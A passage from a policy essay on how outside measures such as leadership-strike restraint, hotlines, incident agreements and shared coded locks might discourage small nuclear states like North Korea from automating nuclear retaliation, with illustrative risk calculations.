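Other measures are meant to make automation less attractive instead of forbidding it. The most direct would be for stronger opponents to renounce attacks on a small state's leaders and nuclear communications. In the formula R = S × O × T, this would raise the chance that someone orders retaliation (O) and the chance that the order arrives (T), without automation. It could also make war less likely. In the earlier example of conventional strikes on a command system, restraint that cut the yearly chance of a strike from 4 to 1 per cent would cut the yearly risk of nuclear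 war from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. The automatic trigger reduced the chance of a strike by the same amount but raised the risk of nuclear war to 0.6 per cent.

Kim would have little reason to believe such a promise after the killing of Khamenei, and South Korea would have to abandon part of its plan for deterring him. If his nuclear orders travel on the same cables as his artillery orders, sparing the cables also protects the artillery. He might also have to tell his enemies which cables to spare.

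India and Pakistan, though enemies, have managed something similar. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, but not air bases or command centres like those India struck near in 2025. The first draft at the 2026 NPT conference would have addressed "interference in communications and command and control", but that wording was removed along with the reference to human control, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

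A hotline might have prevented the launch in the bombed-bunker example, if the opponent had reached somebody able to cancel it. The hotline would need a second terminal outside the capital, since an attack that cuts off the leader may also cut off his telephone. The people receiving the call must also answer it and believe what they hear. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls in April 2023, and an attacker who has just begun a disarming strike has a strong reason to claim that it was a mistake.

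Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which states would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. This might prevent one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. But a government may not want to admit a failure quickly, or may not yet understand it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India took two days to explain publicly what had happened, and Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it. The delay did no lasting harm in peacetime, but two days would be far too long during a war.

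More secure states could also share safety devices such as coded locks. A leader who fears his own officers could then give them mounted weapons in a crisis and withhold the codes until he needed to delegate. But he would have to trust the supplier. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons, but had decided against sharing its coded locks because of legal restrictions. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden "kill switch".

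Help with survivable communications raises the same suspicion, because whoever supplies a network may know how to break into it. It would address North Korea's problem more directly than a lock would, since buried lines and spare transmitters could keep Kim or a deputy in contact with the missile units after an attack, but they would be equally useful for ordering a first strike. Kim might accept a network from China more readily than one from the United States, though Beijing would then share responsibility for how he used it.

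### Safer weapons may be easier to use

Any measure that makes a small arsenal safer may also make its owner more willing to take it out of storage. Suppose, for illustration, that a state runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of an unauthorised launch each day it keeps warheads mounted on its missiles, and that coded locks would halve that risk. Without locks, the leader keeps the warheads mounted for five days of a crisis, for a total risk of about 0.05 per cent. If he trusts the locks enough to keep the warheads mounted for 20 days, the total risk doubles to about 0.1 per cent.

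A leader who is sure of his command system may also bargain harder, or start a conventional clash he would otherwise have avoided, but one who fears losing his weapons within the hour may fire them early. Which effect is larger depends on the measure used to reassure him. Locks and better communications let him do more with his weapons, while restraint by his opponents mainly gives him less reason to hurry.

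Offering Kim locks, radios or a promise to spare his life could also reward him for building nuclear weapons, and this problem is harder to avoid. The offer would treat his arsenal as permanent, an outcome South Korea and Japan have tried to prevent. If the United States gave a guarantee to a ruler with about 60 warheads after attacking Iran, which had none, other governments would have a stronger case for building a bomb.

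Washington and Seoul could quietly take certain bunkers and cables off their target lists so that fewer of their strikes would risk setting off a nuclear response. But Kim would not know of the change, so it would give him no reason to decide against automation.
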